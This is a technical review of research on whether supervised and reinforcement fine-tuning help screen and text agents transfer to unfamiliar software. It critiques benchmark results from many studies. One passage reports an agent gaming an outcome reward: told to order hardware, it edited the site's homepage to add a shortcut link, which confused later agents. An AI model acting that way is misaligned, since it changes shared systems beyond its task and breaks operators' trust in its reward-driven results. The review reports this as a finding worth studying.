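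Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit (2025), in *An Efficient Training Pipeline for Reasoning Graphical User Interface Agents*, put more effort into SFT, selecting 12,000 clean, varied examples from 4.8 million and trying 24 configurations for each training method. Their best plain SFT model, built on the same 3B model as UI-R1, scored 81.4% on ScreenSpot, compared with 83.3% for UI-R1 and 75.7% for UI-R1's SFT baseline. Careful SFT can therefore come close to UI-R1, but it used about 90 times as many examples, and those covered all three platforms.

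The starting model's scores are also in doubt. *Ferret-UI Lite* (Yang, Dou and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apple, lists the 3B model before reinforcement training at 25.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro, more than double the 11.8% in the UI-R1 paper. After training, UI-R1 scored 17.8% and GUI-R1's 3B model scored 25.2%, both below the 25.9% reported for the model they started from. The two starting scores probably differ because of prompts and image sizes. Lu, Chai and colleagues mention that the limit on image size mattered a lot. If prompts and image sizes do explain the difference, some of the apparent gain from reinforcement came from adapting the model to an unfamiliar prompt, which is useful but has little to do with new software.

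A later retest points the same way. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, estimated that about 20% of the labels in AndroidControl, a set of recorded phone tasks, had errors in action types or coordinates. They corrected a test set of 398 steps and ran GUI-R1 and its starting models under one protocol:

| Test | 3B start | GUI-R1-3B | 7B start | GUI-R1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, step instructions | 71.1% | 55.8% | 67.8% | 62.3% |
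| Phone, goal only | 36.4% | 40.0% | 46.5% | 39.7% |
| Web, goal only | 23.4% | 23.6% | 32.5% | 36.9% |

GUI-R1 did worse than its starting model in three of the six comparisons and about the same in one. A team with a competing model ran the retest, and a sample of 398 has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Even so, GUI-R1's gain isn't strong evidence of generalisation if it disappears when someone else writes the prompt.

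### Was it mostly better clicking?

UI-R1's tests on new platforms consist entirely of clicks, so they measure only improvement in clicking. GUI-R1's results are more informative because they also cover the choice of action type. On one web benchmark, its 3B model chose the right action type 56% of the time before training, 77% after SFT and 90% after reinforcement fine-tuning. Its grounding accuracy was 64% before training, 66% after SFT and 87% after reinforcement fine-tuning. Both methods improved the model's choice of action type, but only reinforcement fine-tuning made it much better at locating the target.

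Yang, Dou and colleagues plausibly suggest that reward training has an advantage because it accepts any point inside a button, whereas SFT trains the model to reproduce the exact centre. This difference in what counts as a correct click could explain the advantage without any general difference between memorising and understanding.

Better reasoning seems less likely to have caused the grounding gains. When Lu, Chai and colleagues compared training styles, a model that answered directly scored 32.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro and one that reasoned first scored 29.8%. They concluded that reasoning isn't essential for simple grounding.

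### Adding reinforcement after a large SFT stage

UI-R1 and GUI-R1 skipped SFT. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentCPM-GUI*, added reinforcement to an 8B phone agent that had already been through SFT on 6.9 million examples. These included 470,000 steps that they had recorded in more than 30 Chinese apps, several public English datasets and general image tasks. They scored a step as correct only if the action and all its details matched the recording:

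| Test | After SFT | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| AndroidControl, step instructions | 83.1% | 90.2% |
| AndroidControl, goal only | 69.5% | 69.2% |
| GUI-Odyssey, tasks across several apps | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| AITZ, general Android tasks | 61.1% | 76.4% |
| CAGUI, Chinese apps | 91.5% | 91.3% |

The SFT data included training material from all three English datasets, and CAGUI is a subset of the team's own Chinese corpus, so no language was held out. The table therefore doesn't show success in English and failure in Chinese, or transfer between languages. The team also didn't set aside any apps to test performance on unseen software.

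The team suggests that reinforcement added nothing on two tests because their training sets were large and varied enough for imitation to suffice. That explanation fits CAGUI but not AndroidControl, where reinforcement on the same dataset produced a 7-point gain when the model was given step instructions and none when it was given only the goal. With only the goal, the model must also plan, and recorded actions are least reliable for scoring planning because a goal usually allows more than one sensible next action.

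The experiment also lacks a control. This table compares a model before and after an extra stage of training, whereas Chu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with an equal amount of further SFT.

Apple's Ferret-UI Lite is a 3B agent for phones, desktops and the web. In live tests, single-action reinforcement after SFT raised its success rate from 25% to 28% on AndroidWorld and from 15% to 17.3% on OSWorld-Verified. The AndroidWorld gain is three or four tasks out of 116. Adding 17,000 synthetic trajectories to the SFT data had earlier raised the AndroidWorld score by 5.6 points, so more demonstrations helped this model more than reinforcement did.

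Yang, Dou and colleagues also found that reinforcement helped most after a short SFT stage, which suggests that the two methods partly teach the same things. They then varied the reward. Rewarding only the action type made the agent much worse, and rewarding only grounding improved its taps without raising task success above the SFT level. The agent completed more tasks only when the reward covered both, and it did best when near misses earned partial credit.

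### Penalising actions that would have worked

GUI-Libra calls the Ctrl+S problem "partial verifiability". An action that matches the recording is almost certainly valid, barring label errors, but one that doesn't match may still be valid, because an agent can often reach the same page through a menu, a search box or a shortcut. This differs from a maths problem with one right answer, where a mismatch means an error.

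Some scoring rules, such as those in AgentCPM-GUI and GUI-Libra, give no partial credit for a click in the wrong place. Under these rules, pressing Ctrl+S in the save example would not score below clicking the printer icon. It would still count as a failure, and GRPO would make it less likely whenever another attempt in the group matched the recording.

When the demonstration clicks the save icon, SFT also makes Ctrl+S less likely. In this respect, single-action reinforcement is closer to imitation than to training that rewards finishing the task. The model can word its own reasoning and click anywhere on the target, but success still means matching the action a person recorded. An agent trained this way could learn the preferred route in one program and be slow to try another in a program that lacks it.

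Yang, Wu and colleagues reduced the damage by shrinking the penalty for a mismatch when few of the model's attempts match the recording. The idea is that if seven of eight attempts match, the eighth is probably a mistake, but if only one matches, the other seven may include valid alternatives. This raised a 4B model's AndroidWorld score from 39.1% to 42.6%, a gain of about four tasks, but the team found the method sensitive to its settings.

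### From single actions to finished tasks

Nearly all of these results measure the share of single steps that match a recording, while a user cares whether the task gets done. Yang, Wu and colleagues derived a bound that connects the two:

$$J \ge 1 - H\,C\,(1 - M - \eta)$$

Here $J$ is the probability of completing the task and $H$ is the maximum number of steps. $M$ is the probability of matching the recorded action, and $\eta$ is the probability of choosing a different valid action, both averaged over the recorded screens. $C$ measures how much the screens the agent visits differ from the recorded ones, and is at least 1.

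An agent with a 90% matching score on a ten-step task with $C = 1$ is certain to succeed if every mismatch is a valid alternative, because $\eta$ is then 0.1. If every mismatch is a mistake, $\eta$ is 0 and the bound gives no guarantee of success. The matching score is the same in both cases because it can't measure $\eta$.

The bound also assumes that the agent never reaches a screen outside the recorded distribution. That assumption fails at the first screenshot of a new application, so the bound's guarantee does not apply to new interfaces.

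GUI-Libra's experiments show the same mismatch in practice. The team trained a 3B model in stages and tested it on recorded steps and on live AndroidWorld tasks:

| Version | Web steps | Phone steps, goal only | AndroidWorld tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.4% | 36.4% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary SFT | 28.5% | 45.7% | 5.2% |
| Improved SFT | 32.0% | 44.5% | 13.0% |
| Improved SFT, answering without reasoning | 37.1% | 42.7% | 8.7% |
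| Improved SFT, then reinforcement | 42.7% | 55.8% | 25.2% |

Improved SFT mixes examples with and without reasoning and gives more weight to the words that specify the action and its coordinates, because long reasoning passages dominate the loss in ordinary SFT. These changes more than doubled task success, though accuracy on phone steps fell slightly. Telling the same model to skip its reasoning raised accuracy on web steps by 5 points but cut task success by a third, so choosing between the two versions by web-step accuracy alone would have favored the one that completed fewer tasks.

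The last row is the best evidence here for single-action reinforcement. Reinforcement training nearly doubled live task success over a well-tuned SFT model, using only recorded data. But there was again no control with an equal amount of further SFT, and the comparison doesn't separate apps that appear in the training recordings from apps that don't. The result is valuable evidence of transfer from recordings to live use, but not of transfer to new software.

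Penalizing drift from the SFT model during reinforcement training made step accuracy a better predictor of AndroidWorld success. The correlation between the two across training checkpoints was 0.89 with the penalty and 0.63 without it. Without the penalty, test performance also got worse even as the training reward rose. The checkpoints came from both 3B and 7B models, so some of the correlation may reflect model size.

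Training a model to click more accurately can also make its decisions worse. When the team added 20,000 pure grounding examples to reinforcement training for a 4B model, its ScreenSpot-Pro score rose from 54.3% to 61.4%, but its accuracy on web steps fell from 49.1% to 43.9%. A worse agent could therefore score higher on the grounding benchmarks that made UI-R1 look promising.

### What live environments changed

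Luo and colleagues had already noted that because their method trains a model on single images, with no interaction, the model can't trace a failure back through its earlier actions. *GSAR* (2026), which proposes a newer reward for phone agents, describes how later work moved to scoring outcomes with a verifier.

With an outcome reward, saving with Ctrl+S earns full credit, and the agent has to deal with the results of its own mistakes. But the team has to run the software and trust the verifier, and a single score at the end makes it hard to tell which of thirty actions was wrong. This may be why Xiaomi's team kept a single-action stage and followed it with live training.

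Live training also allows a better test of transfer. Researchers can train an agent on some desktop programs and count the tasks it finishes in others, whereas the 2025 comparisons of SFT and reinforcement fine-tuning tested only single clicks in unfamiliar programs.

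## Imitation alone: how the demonstrations decide what transfers

If SFT alone transferred well to unfamiliar software, the cost of building live practice environments would be hard to justify. Developers have trained agents on several large sets of demonstrations, but only some of their experiments left any software out of training.

### Fifteen thousand phone demonstrations

The first careful measurement came from Google, in *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (Li, Bishop and colleagues, 2024). Over a year, 20 annotators recorded everyday tasks on Android phones. The resulting dataset, AndroidControl, has 15,283 demonstrations in 833 apps, and each task has an overall goal and an instruction for every step.

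They tested on four sets of demonstrations. One was a random sample from the same mix as the training data. The others used apps, tasks or whole categories of app that were absent from training. The model was PaLM 2S, a Google language model, which read a text list of the elements on the screen instead of a screenshot. These are the shares of single steps it got right:

| Training demonstrations | Same mix, goal only | New apps, goal only | New categories, goal only | Same mix, step instructions | New apps, step instructions |
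|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26.9% | 25.7% | 25.1% | 55.7% | 56.9% |
| 100 | 43.3% | 42.4% | 42.1% | 58.6% | 62.7% |
| 1,000 | 57.6% | 51.1% | 50.2% | 72.3% | 71.0% |
| 10,000 | 69.6% | 57.7% | 58.9% | 81.9% | 76.3% |
| 13,604 (all) | 70.8% | 58.5% | 57.4% | 83.2% | 78.5% |

Imitation did transfer. When the agent was given only the goal, its accuracy in new apps more than doubled as the training data grew, and never fell. But its accuracy on the familiar mix grew faster, so the gap widened from 1 point to 12. When it was given step instructions, the gap stayed below 6 points. That makes sense, because finding the button that an instruction describes is similar in any app, while the steps needed to reach a goal depend on the app.

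The researchers used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. When the model trained on all the demonstrations and was given only the goal, making that set 16 times larger raised accuracy on the familiar mix from 65.5% to 70.8%. Accuracy in new apps barely changed, from 58.7% to 58.5%. The model apparently used the extra weights to learn the training apps.

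Each tenfold increase in demonstrations raised accuracy by about 13 points on the familiar mix and about 10 in new software. To finish 95% of five-step tasks, an agent needs about 99% accuracy per step, since $0.99^5 \approx 0.95$. Li and colleagues extrapolated that this would require 2 million demonstrations for familiar software and 150 million for new software. At their annotators' pace, recording 150 million would take nearly 10,000 years.

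The 150 million figure is very uncertain. It comes from extending a trend line to 11,000 times the size of the largest training set, and it assumes that the extra demonstrations would resemble the existing ones. The labelling errors that GUI-Libra found in AndroidControl may also make 99% unreachable with any amount of data. The finding that performance grows more slowly in new apps is much better supported. The study doesn't show that reinforcement fine-tuning would have done better, because it didn't test it.

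### When demonstrations made an agent worse

AgentNet is a set of 22,625 desktop tasks that people recorded on their own computers, using more than 140 applications and 190 websites. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) released it along with agents trained on it. *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report* (Jung, Lu and colleagues, 2026) then used AgentNet to continue training UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an open agent from ByteDance. After one pass through the data, the agent's success rate on OSWorld tasks fell from 26.3% to 8–10%.

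Jung and colleagues built a replacement, ProCUA-SFT, without human demonstrations. Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI, invented the tasks and also carried them out:

1. A script fills a Linux desktop with real content, such as spreadsheets from Excel forums or presentations from a research archive. Some desktops use OSWorld's own setup files instead.
2. Kimi K2.5 looks at the desktop and proposes a goal, along with five conditions that must hold, such as "Does Q3.xlsx exist on the Desktop?"
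3. Under a different prompt, the same model checks each condition. If one fails, it proposes another goal. Part of the dataset skipped this check.
4. The model attempts the task and declares success or failure itself.
5. Every step becomes a training example, with the latest three screenshots as images and older steps as a text summary. The trained agent sees the same layout when it is in use.

The team collected 93,000 trajectories over 2,484 combinations of applications and turned them into 3.1 million training examples.

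| | AgentNet | ProCUA-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | People | Kimi K2.5 |
| Platforms | Mostly Windows and macOS | Linux |
| Average length | About 19 steps | About 30 steps |
| Clicks as a share of actions | 63% | 41% |
| Training updates in one pass | 750 | About 4,800 |
| UI-TARS on OSWorld afterwards | 8–10% | 45.0% |

Jung and colleagues blame AgentNet's narrow tasks, its lack of complex work across applications and its annotators' mistakes. They add that ProCUA-SFT has longer trajectories, relies more on the keyboard and is closer to OSWorld's mix of applications. These explanations are plausible, but the two datasets differ in all these ways at once, so we can't tell from the comparison which differences mattered.

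The training curve for ProCUA-SFT, the better dataset, starts at 11.7%, so the agent's score also fell far below its original 26.3% on this dataset at first. We would expect this if UI-TARS had to drop its own way of writing actions and reasoning before it could use a new one. After about 700 updates on an unselected sample of ProCUA-SFT, the agent was back up to 27.3%, but it had made no such recovery after 750 updates on AgentNet. A change of format could therefore explain the initial fall, but it doesn't by itself explain why the agent recovered on only one of the datasets.

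Wang and colleagues, who created AgentNet, got the opposite result when they fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B, a general model rather than a finished agent. Its OSWorld score rose from 9.8% with 7,000 Ubuntu trajectories to 18.5% with 10,000 from Ubuntu and 17,000 from Windows and macOS. They concluded that data from another platform can help "rather than causing negative transfer", though some of the gain may have come from the 3,000 extra Ubuntu trajectories.

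How the team prepared the recordings also made a large difference. Training on about 27,000 trajectories of bare screenshots and actions gave only 4.4%. For the run that reached 18.5%, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write reasoning for each step, including comments on earlier mistakes, and mixed in grounding examples and general text. The fall in UI-TARS's score therefore isn't good evidence that the AgentNet recordings themselves are bad.

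A finished agent also has more computer-use skill to lose than a general model. Other developers seem to worry about this. *Mano Technical Report* (2025) converted the actions in OpenCUA's trajectories to its own format and adjusted the reasoning before training on them. *CUA-Master* (2026) restarts every round of SFT from the same base model, adding new data to the old, to avoid drift. These precautions are sensible, but they don't show what caused UI-TARS's fall. Rewriting AgentNet in UI-TARS's native format and training again would be a good test.

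The 45.0% also shows that an agent can learn new tasks in familiar applications, the easiest of the five levels of novelty, rather than that it can handle new software. Jung and colleagues report results only on OSWorld, which features LibreOffice programs heavily, and those programs account for nearly half of ProCUA-SFT's labelled trajectories. Some training desktops came from OSWorld's setup files, so the agent may even have practised on the test's starting screens.

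### Training on eight programs and testing on eight others

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Universe*, come much closer to testing unfamiliar software. They used SFT alone to train Qwen3.5-9B to combine clicks with written commands specific to each application. The 4,923 demonstrations came from Kimi K2.5 and covered 16 desktop programs. GPT-5.4 scored every attempt, and the team kept only those with at least 0.75 out of 1.

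The paper's headline result is a gain of 16.8 points on OSWorld. This is easy to misread, because it compares the trained model with commands to the same trained model without them:

| Model | Screen only | Screen and commands |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.7% | 24.6% |
| After training on 16 programs | 23.4% | 40.2% |

When the agent had to work through the screen, training added only 1.7 percentage points, or about four of the 244 tasks. The model mostly learned to use commands. On the team's own benchmark, commands made up a quarter of the trained model's actions and none of the starting model's.

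All eight OSWorld applications in the test were also in training. In an appendix, however, Shi and colleagues report a version trained only on the other eight programs, which include Blender, Audacity and Zotero. With commands available, its OSWorld score rose from 24.2% to 27.4%, while the version also trained on the test applications reached 40.2%. Only about a fifth of the improvement remained when the test programs were left out of training.

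Both gains are uncertain. The 3.2-point gain amounts to about eight tasks in a single training run, and the largest improvement, 13 points in Thunderbird, is two tasks out of 15. The version trained on eight programs also had only 60% as many training steps. The 40.2% may be too high, since the scores for individual applications average about 38%, and the text in one place gives the full gain as 13.2 points instead of 16. If the full gain was 13.2 points, about a quarter of it transferred.

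The agent did better with a new set of tools for the same applications. On OSWorld-MCP, which offers 158 tools in a format absent from training, the fully trained model scored 28.7%, against 20.9% for the starting model, a gain of about 19 tasks. Shi and colleagues' training covered about 400 commands, with each program's own list in the prompt, so reading the list would have helped their model during training. The result fits Lin and colleagues' finding on Sokoban that varied commands in training help SFT transfer to new ones.

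### Which properties of the demonstrations matter

The evidence is strongest for coverage. Training on the test applications made the largest difference in Shi and colleagues' experiment, and training on a wide range of other software also seems to help. In *Gym-Anything*, Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026) built environments for 200 programs and trained a 2-billion-parameter model on a stronger model's successful attempts. They report that the model performed better as the number of training programs increased, and that it generalised to programs left out of training.

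Jung and colleagues tested coverage more directly by choosing different samples from one pool of trajectories and training on each for about 700 updates. A sample spread evenly over combinations of applications gave 30.9% on OSWorld, compared with 27.3% for an unselected sample and 24.9% for one spread over types of action. The 3.6-point gain over the unselected sample is about 13 tasks, and the pool already covered the test's applications, so this is weaker evidence about new software than Aggarwal and colleagues' result.

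Demonstrations from one platform can also help on another, though less than demonstrations from the target platform. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on Ubuntu recordings did better on OSWorld, while those trained on Windows and macOS recordings did better on WindowsAgentArena. The difference was smaller on WindowsAgentArena, which shares some programs with OSWorld. They suggest that knowledge of a program partly transfers between operating systems.

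The case for verifying demonstrations depends on what is checked. The recorded actions presumably need to be correct, but the evidence for this is indirect. Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Watch and Learn*, trained a model to infer the action between two successive screenshots, and it was more accurate than off-the-shelf models. They used it to turn online tutorials into 53,125 trajectories, and fine-tuning on these raised open models' OSWorld success by up to 11 points. That gain alone doesn't show how much the accuracy of the inferred actions mattered.

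There is even less evidence that checking whether the whole task succeeded improves transfer. Shi and colleagues' judge was very accurate, with human reviewers confirming that 475 of the 480 attempts it accepted were complete successes. But Shi and colleagues didn't train a second model on unfiltered attempts, so we don't know how much the filter contributed. ProCUA-SFT had no outside check on completion, only on whether some of the tasks were possible, and it still produced a large gain. Filtering out failures is probably worthwhile, but the idea that it helps on new software is a conjecture.

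Demonstrations can be useful even when they contain mistakes. Wang and colleagues left the wrong steps in their recordings but didn't train the model to reproduce them. The written reasoning for later steps described the errors and how to correct them. In a comparison on 17,000 trajectories, OSWorld success was 15.3% with this kind of reasoning and 11.5% with a shorter style.

*CUA-Lite* (2026) provides a cleaner test of reasoning, because it trains the same 4-billion-parameter model on GPT-5.5's attempts with and without the reasoning:

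| Training | Desktop | Browser | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reasoning on | 27.1% | 14.8% | 13.9% |
| SFT without reasoning | 37.2% | 48.7% | 21.4% |
| SFT with reasoning | 44.8% | 60.0% | 26.8% |

Reasoning made demonstrations more effective overall, adding 5 to 11 points on every platform. But the scores don't separate familiar programs from new ones, so they don't show whether reasoning helps with transfer in particular.

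The idea that demonstrations should match the learner is mostly conjecture for screen agents, though the theoretical argument for it is good. As *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) points out, a teacher's recordings cover only the situations the teacher got into, and a student is likely to leave those situations sooner in a new program. Hou and colleagues' results on text also favour solutions from a model closely related to the learner over those from a stronger model. Lu, Feng and colleagues found that SFT on images transferred better without the examples hardest for the learner.

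For screen agents, the main evidence is UI-TARS's fall on AgentNet, which has several other possible explanations. A better experiment would be to train one copy of an agent on a teacher's successes and another on the agent's own successes at the same tasks, then test both on programs left out of training.

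## Text-based agents tested on new goals, new tasks and new environments

*How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2025) trained agents that read web pages as text, using both a teacher model's successful attempts and the student model's own. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also used text-based agents, and moved them between very different environments, such as a shop and a household.

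### What a text agent doesn't have to do

A text agent gets a web page either as HTML (the page's source code) or as an accessibility tree (the outline of buttons, fields and headings that browsers supply to screen readers). It acts by naming an element, so to save a document it would write something like "click element 37" without having to locate the save icon on the screen.

Text-based agents need little grounding, the skill on which reinforcement fine-tuning had its clearest lead over SFT in the single-action studies. Their results are therefore mainly evidence about planning, reading and following a format.

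Reading pages as text also changes which interfaces are difficult for an agent. For *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built six versions of each of three websites, modelled on different eras of web design, with the same tasks and data. Some of the oldest versions put the search box at the bottom of the page, which is awkward for anyone navigating by sight, but their simple code can make them easier for a text agent. They found that agents using screenshots were vulnerable to changes of version, while text agents became brittle once fine-tuned on a single version.

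Text captures some interfaces poorly. *Region4Web* (2026) notes that pages drawn on a canvas, as many graphics tools are, and pages with poorly labelled code give weaker structural cues. In *Read More, Think More* (2026), stronger proprietary models did better on workplace tasks with HTML than with the accessibility tree, while weaker open models often did worse with HTML. A small model's score therefore depends partly on which text format the researchers chose.

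### A teacher's successes, the student's own, or both

Vattikonda and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B attempt web tasks and kept its successful trajectories, including the reasoning. They used SFT to train a smaller student, Llama 3.1 8B, to imitate these trajectories, and switched to GRPO at various points during SFT. They also tried each method alone, and repeated the experiment with a 72B teacher and a 7B student from the Qwen 2.5 family. The Qwen results labelled "RL" used rejection fine-tuning, in which the student imitates its own successes, because they found it more stable.

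The two benchmarks were MiniWoB++ and WorkArena. MiniWoB++ has single-page exercises, such as picking a date, that take two to five steps. WorkArena has tasks of three to ten steps in ServiceNow, a workplace platform. A "new goal" is a training task with different details filled in, while a "new task" is one left out of training.

| Model | MiniWoB++, new goals | MiniWoB++, new tasks | WorkArena, new goals | WorkArena, new tasks |
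|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama student, untrained | 29.5% | 36.4% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| GRPO only | 43.5% | 43.5% | 8.0% | 11.5% |
| SFT only | 55.2% | 56.7% | 28.4% | 26.4% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 67.2% | 63.3% | 35.4% | 28.8% |
| Llama teacher | 63.2% | 61.9% | 36.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen student, untrained | 32.8% | 37.0% | 5.2% | 10.0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning only | 52.5% | 53.0% | 4.5% | 7.0% |
| SFT only | 57.0% | 56.5% | 25.0% | 21.0% |
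| SFT, then rejection fine-tuning | 65.0% | 61.5% | 32.5% | 25.0% |
| Qwen teacher | 61.0% | 59.0% | 33.3% | 27.0% |

On new tasks, SFT alone beat GRPO alone by 13 points on MiniWoB++ and 15 on WorkArena. These results show no sign of the collapse that Chu and colleagues saw when they continued SFT on the card game. But SFT had the advantage of drawing on the knowledge of a model nearly nine times the student's size.

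The Qwen rows compare training a student on a teacher's successes with training it on its own. On new MiniWoB++ tasks, the two methods did about equally well, at 56.5% and 53.0%, with standard errors of 3.5 points each. On new WorkArena tasks, the student scored 21.0% when trained on the teacher's successes and 7.0% when trained on its own. The untrained student could do only about 5% of the WorkArena training tasks, so it had very few successes of its own to imitate.

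The student trained with both methods did best in every column. While one copy practised, the other continued SFT, a control missing from AgentCPM-GUI and GUI-Libra. On WorkArena, both copies started from four epochs (passes through the data) of SFT and continued to epoch 20, so the extra gain from practice is unlikely to come just from more training.

But that extra gain was smaller on new tasks. Averaged over both model families and both benchmarks, practice after SFT added 8.6 points on new goals and 4.5 on new tasks. SFT itself had added 22.5 and 18.3 over the untrained student. The gain on new tasks was therefore about half the gain on new goals for practice, and about four fifths for SFT. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact ratios, because the 2.4-point GRPO gain on new WorkArena tasks is smaller than its standard error. The team also picked checkpoints by their scores on new goals,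 which inflates the new-goal results.

Rejection fine-tuning after SFT helped about as much as GRPO did. This suggests that training on its own attempts may matter more for the student model than being penalised for failures, which fits Hou and colleagues' results on general reasoning. This is weak evidence, though, because the two algorithms ran on different model families.

### How new the new tasks were

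The "new task" column covers the easiest of the five levels of novelty, a new task in known software. WorkArena's test set has seven tasks, including ordering an Apple Watch, after training that included ordering an iPad Mini and an iPad Pro, and sorting a list of assets, after training on sorting lists of hardware, incidents and users. MiniWoB++ tests agents on an easy version of a tab-clicking exercise after training them on the medium and hard versions.

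There are ten goals for each of the seven WorkArena tasks, so GRPO's gain of 2.4 points is fewer than two goals out of 70. The test set is also easier than the training set for some agents, which makes the drop from one column to the next hard to interpret.

Reinforcement learning couldn't teach the student model skills that it never managed to use. Of WorkArena's 33 tasks, 14 stayed completely unsolved after both supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning, including many that involve sorting and filtering. Vattikonda and colleagues attribute this to the teacher model's own limits and the lack of reward.

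Some agents also found shortcuts that wouldn't help anywhere else. One agent, told to order hardware through a catalogue, edited its homepage to add a direct link to the order form. The order went through, so the agent earned the reward, but the link remained and confused agents that used the site later. An outcome reward can teach tricks like this, which depend on administrator rights that a new application may not grant.

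### When to stop imitating

To compare the methods at equal cost, the team counted floating-point operations, or FLOPs. For a run that switches to reinforcement after $t_b$ steps of SFT, the total is

$$F(t_b) = F_{\text{SFT}}(t_b) + F_{\text{RL}}$$

The first term includes the student's SFT and the teacher's attempts, even the failures the team discarded. The second includes the student's own attempts and the training on them.

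On MiniWoB++, SFT alone reached its highest score on new tasks after about 11 exaFLOPs ($11 \times 10^{18}$ operations) of training. A run that switched from SFT to GRPO reached the same score after about 6 exaFLOPs. The best time to switch was early in SFT but not at the very beginning, much as Jin and colleagues found on the card game.

The saving depends heavily on how the team counted the teacher's compute. Their formula assumes that training on a token takes four times as much compute as generating one with the same model. By parameter count, generating a token with the 70B teacher takes about 70 units and training the 8B student on it takes about 32, so the teacher accounts for roughly two thirds of the compute for SFT. The appendix counts the teacher's share again in every epoch. If later epochs reused the same trajectories, as is common, the formula overstates the compute for SFT,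 and the saving could shrink or disappear. A team that already has demonstrations also wouldn't need compute to generate them.

The 1,370 configurations in the study's abstract served a different purpose, which was to find good settings for reinforcement. The team varied ten settings at random, such as the learning rate and the sampling temperature, and started from the untrained student or from one of two SFT checkpoints. They then used a bootstrap:

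1. Draw a new sample from the completed runs, with repeats allowed. Give runs with rarely tried values more weight.
2. Find the best run in the sample and note its settings.
3. Repeat 1,000 times and count how often each value wins.

Resampling shows how much a conclusion depends on a few lucky runs, without repeating every run. It can't produce a better run than the best one observed, so it tends to underestimate what a setting could achieve, although the paper calls the estimates unbiased. As the team acknowledges, it also can't make up for combinations that the random search missed.

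The best reinforcement learning settings depended on the amount of SFT. Concentrating on partly mastered tasks helped the student without SFT but hurt the students with it, and feedback about invalid actions helped only without SFT. A study that tunes these settings after SFT and reuses them for reinforcement learning alone would therefore underestimate how well it performs.

### Trained in one environment, tested in four others

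Xi and colleagues tested much larger changes. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B in one text environment at a time and tested each model in all five:

- WebShop, a simulated online shop
- SearchQA, answering questions with a search engine
- TextCraft, crafting items as in Minecraft
- ALFWorld, household chores described in text
- BabyAI, moving around a grid and handling objects

These are the 7B model's scores out of 100, averaged over eight attempts per task:

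| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | – |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 | +3.1 |
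| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** | −3.2 |

On average, training raised the score by 41.5 points in the training environment and 3.4 points in the others. Training on WebShop was typical, with a gain of 57.9 points on WebShop and 4.8 elsewhere. Most of the transfer was to BabyAI, where scores rose by an average of 10.6 points after training in a different environment. Excluding BabyAI, the average gain in unfamiliar environments falls to about 1.7 points.

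Reinforcement fine-tuning generalised far better within one environment than between environments. When the 7B model trained only on WebShop's easy tasks, its score on the hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the weak transfer between environments. The model learned a lot about using WebShop, but most of it didn't apply elsewhere.

### Why some transfers worked

Xi and colleagues attribute the pattern to three differences between environments, one of which is how much prior knowledge the agent needs. TextCraft and BabyAI require little, and nearly every model improved on them, whereas answering SearchQA questions requires some knowledge of the world.

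The second factor is the observations the agent receives. SearchQA and WebShop both return long search results, and training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points. In one example, the untrained model pasted the whole instruction into the shop's search bar and got irrelevant products, while the model trained on SearchQA searched for the key details and picked the right item.

The third is the action format. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, but WebShop doesn't. Xi and colleagues think the 7B model came to rely on the list, which would explain why training on BabyAI cut its WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. They also suggest that ALFWorld and SearchQA are hard to transfer to because both environments reject invalid actions and reward only complete success. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens." for every invalid action, which doesn't help the agent correct it.

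The search example is convincing, but other results don't fit the rest of the explanation. Training on BabyAI nearly doubled the 3B model's WebShop score, from 15.3 to 28.4, even though that model had been given the same lists of actions. Strict rules and sparse rewards also can't fully explain the ALFWorld results. TextCraft matches ALFWorld on all five properties that Xi and colleagues use to classify the environments, yet training on other environments raised TextCraft scores by 4.2 points on average and lowered ALFWorld scores by 1.4.

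Several explanations would fit the table because it covers only five environments, which differ in many ways at once. Training on BabyAI without the list of actions would directly test the most interesting one. More training runs would also help, since averaging eight attempts reduces noise in testing but not variation between training runs.

### Training on several environments

Xi and colleagues also trained the 7B model in two environments, one after the other, in all 20 ordered pairs. Training in the second environment lowered the score in the first by only 2 points on average. The largest drop was 9.3 points, on TextCraft when the model was then trained on SearchQA.

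Their full results only weakly support their claim that these models also match or beat single-environment training in the second environment. The two-stage model scored lower than the single-environment model in 15 of the 20 pairs, and averaged 2.3 points lower across all 20. The largest shortfall was on BabyAI, where training on ALFWorld first gave a score of 75.6, compared with 88.8 for training on BabyAI alone.

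Adding a second training environment also did little for transfer. Training in two environments raised scores in the other three by an average of 3.8 points over the untrained model, compared with 3.4 points after training in one. Results varied a lot between pairs. Training in ALFWorld and then SearchQA raised the average score in the other three environments by 15 points, while training in ALFWorld and then WebShop lowered it by 5.

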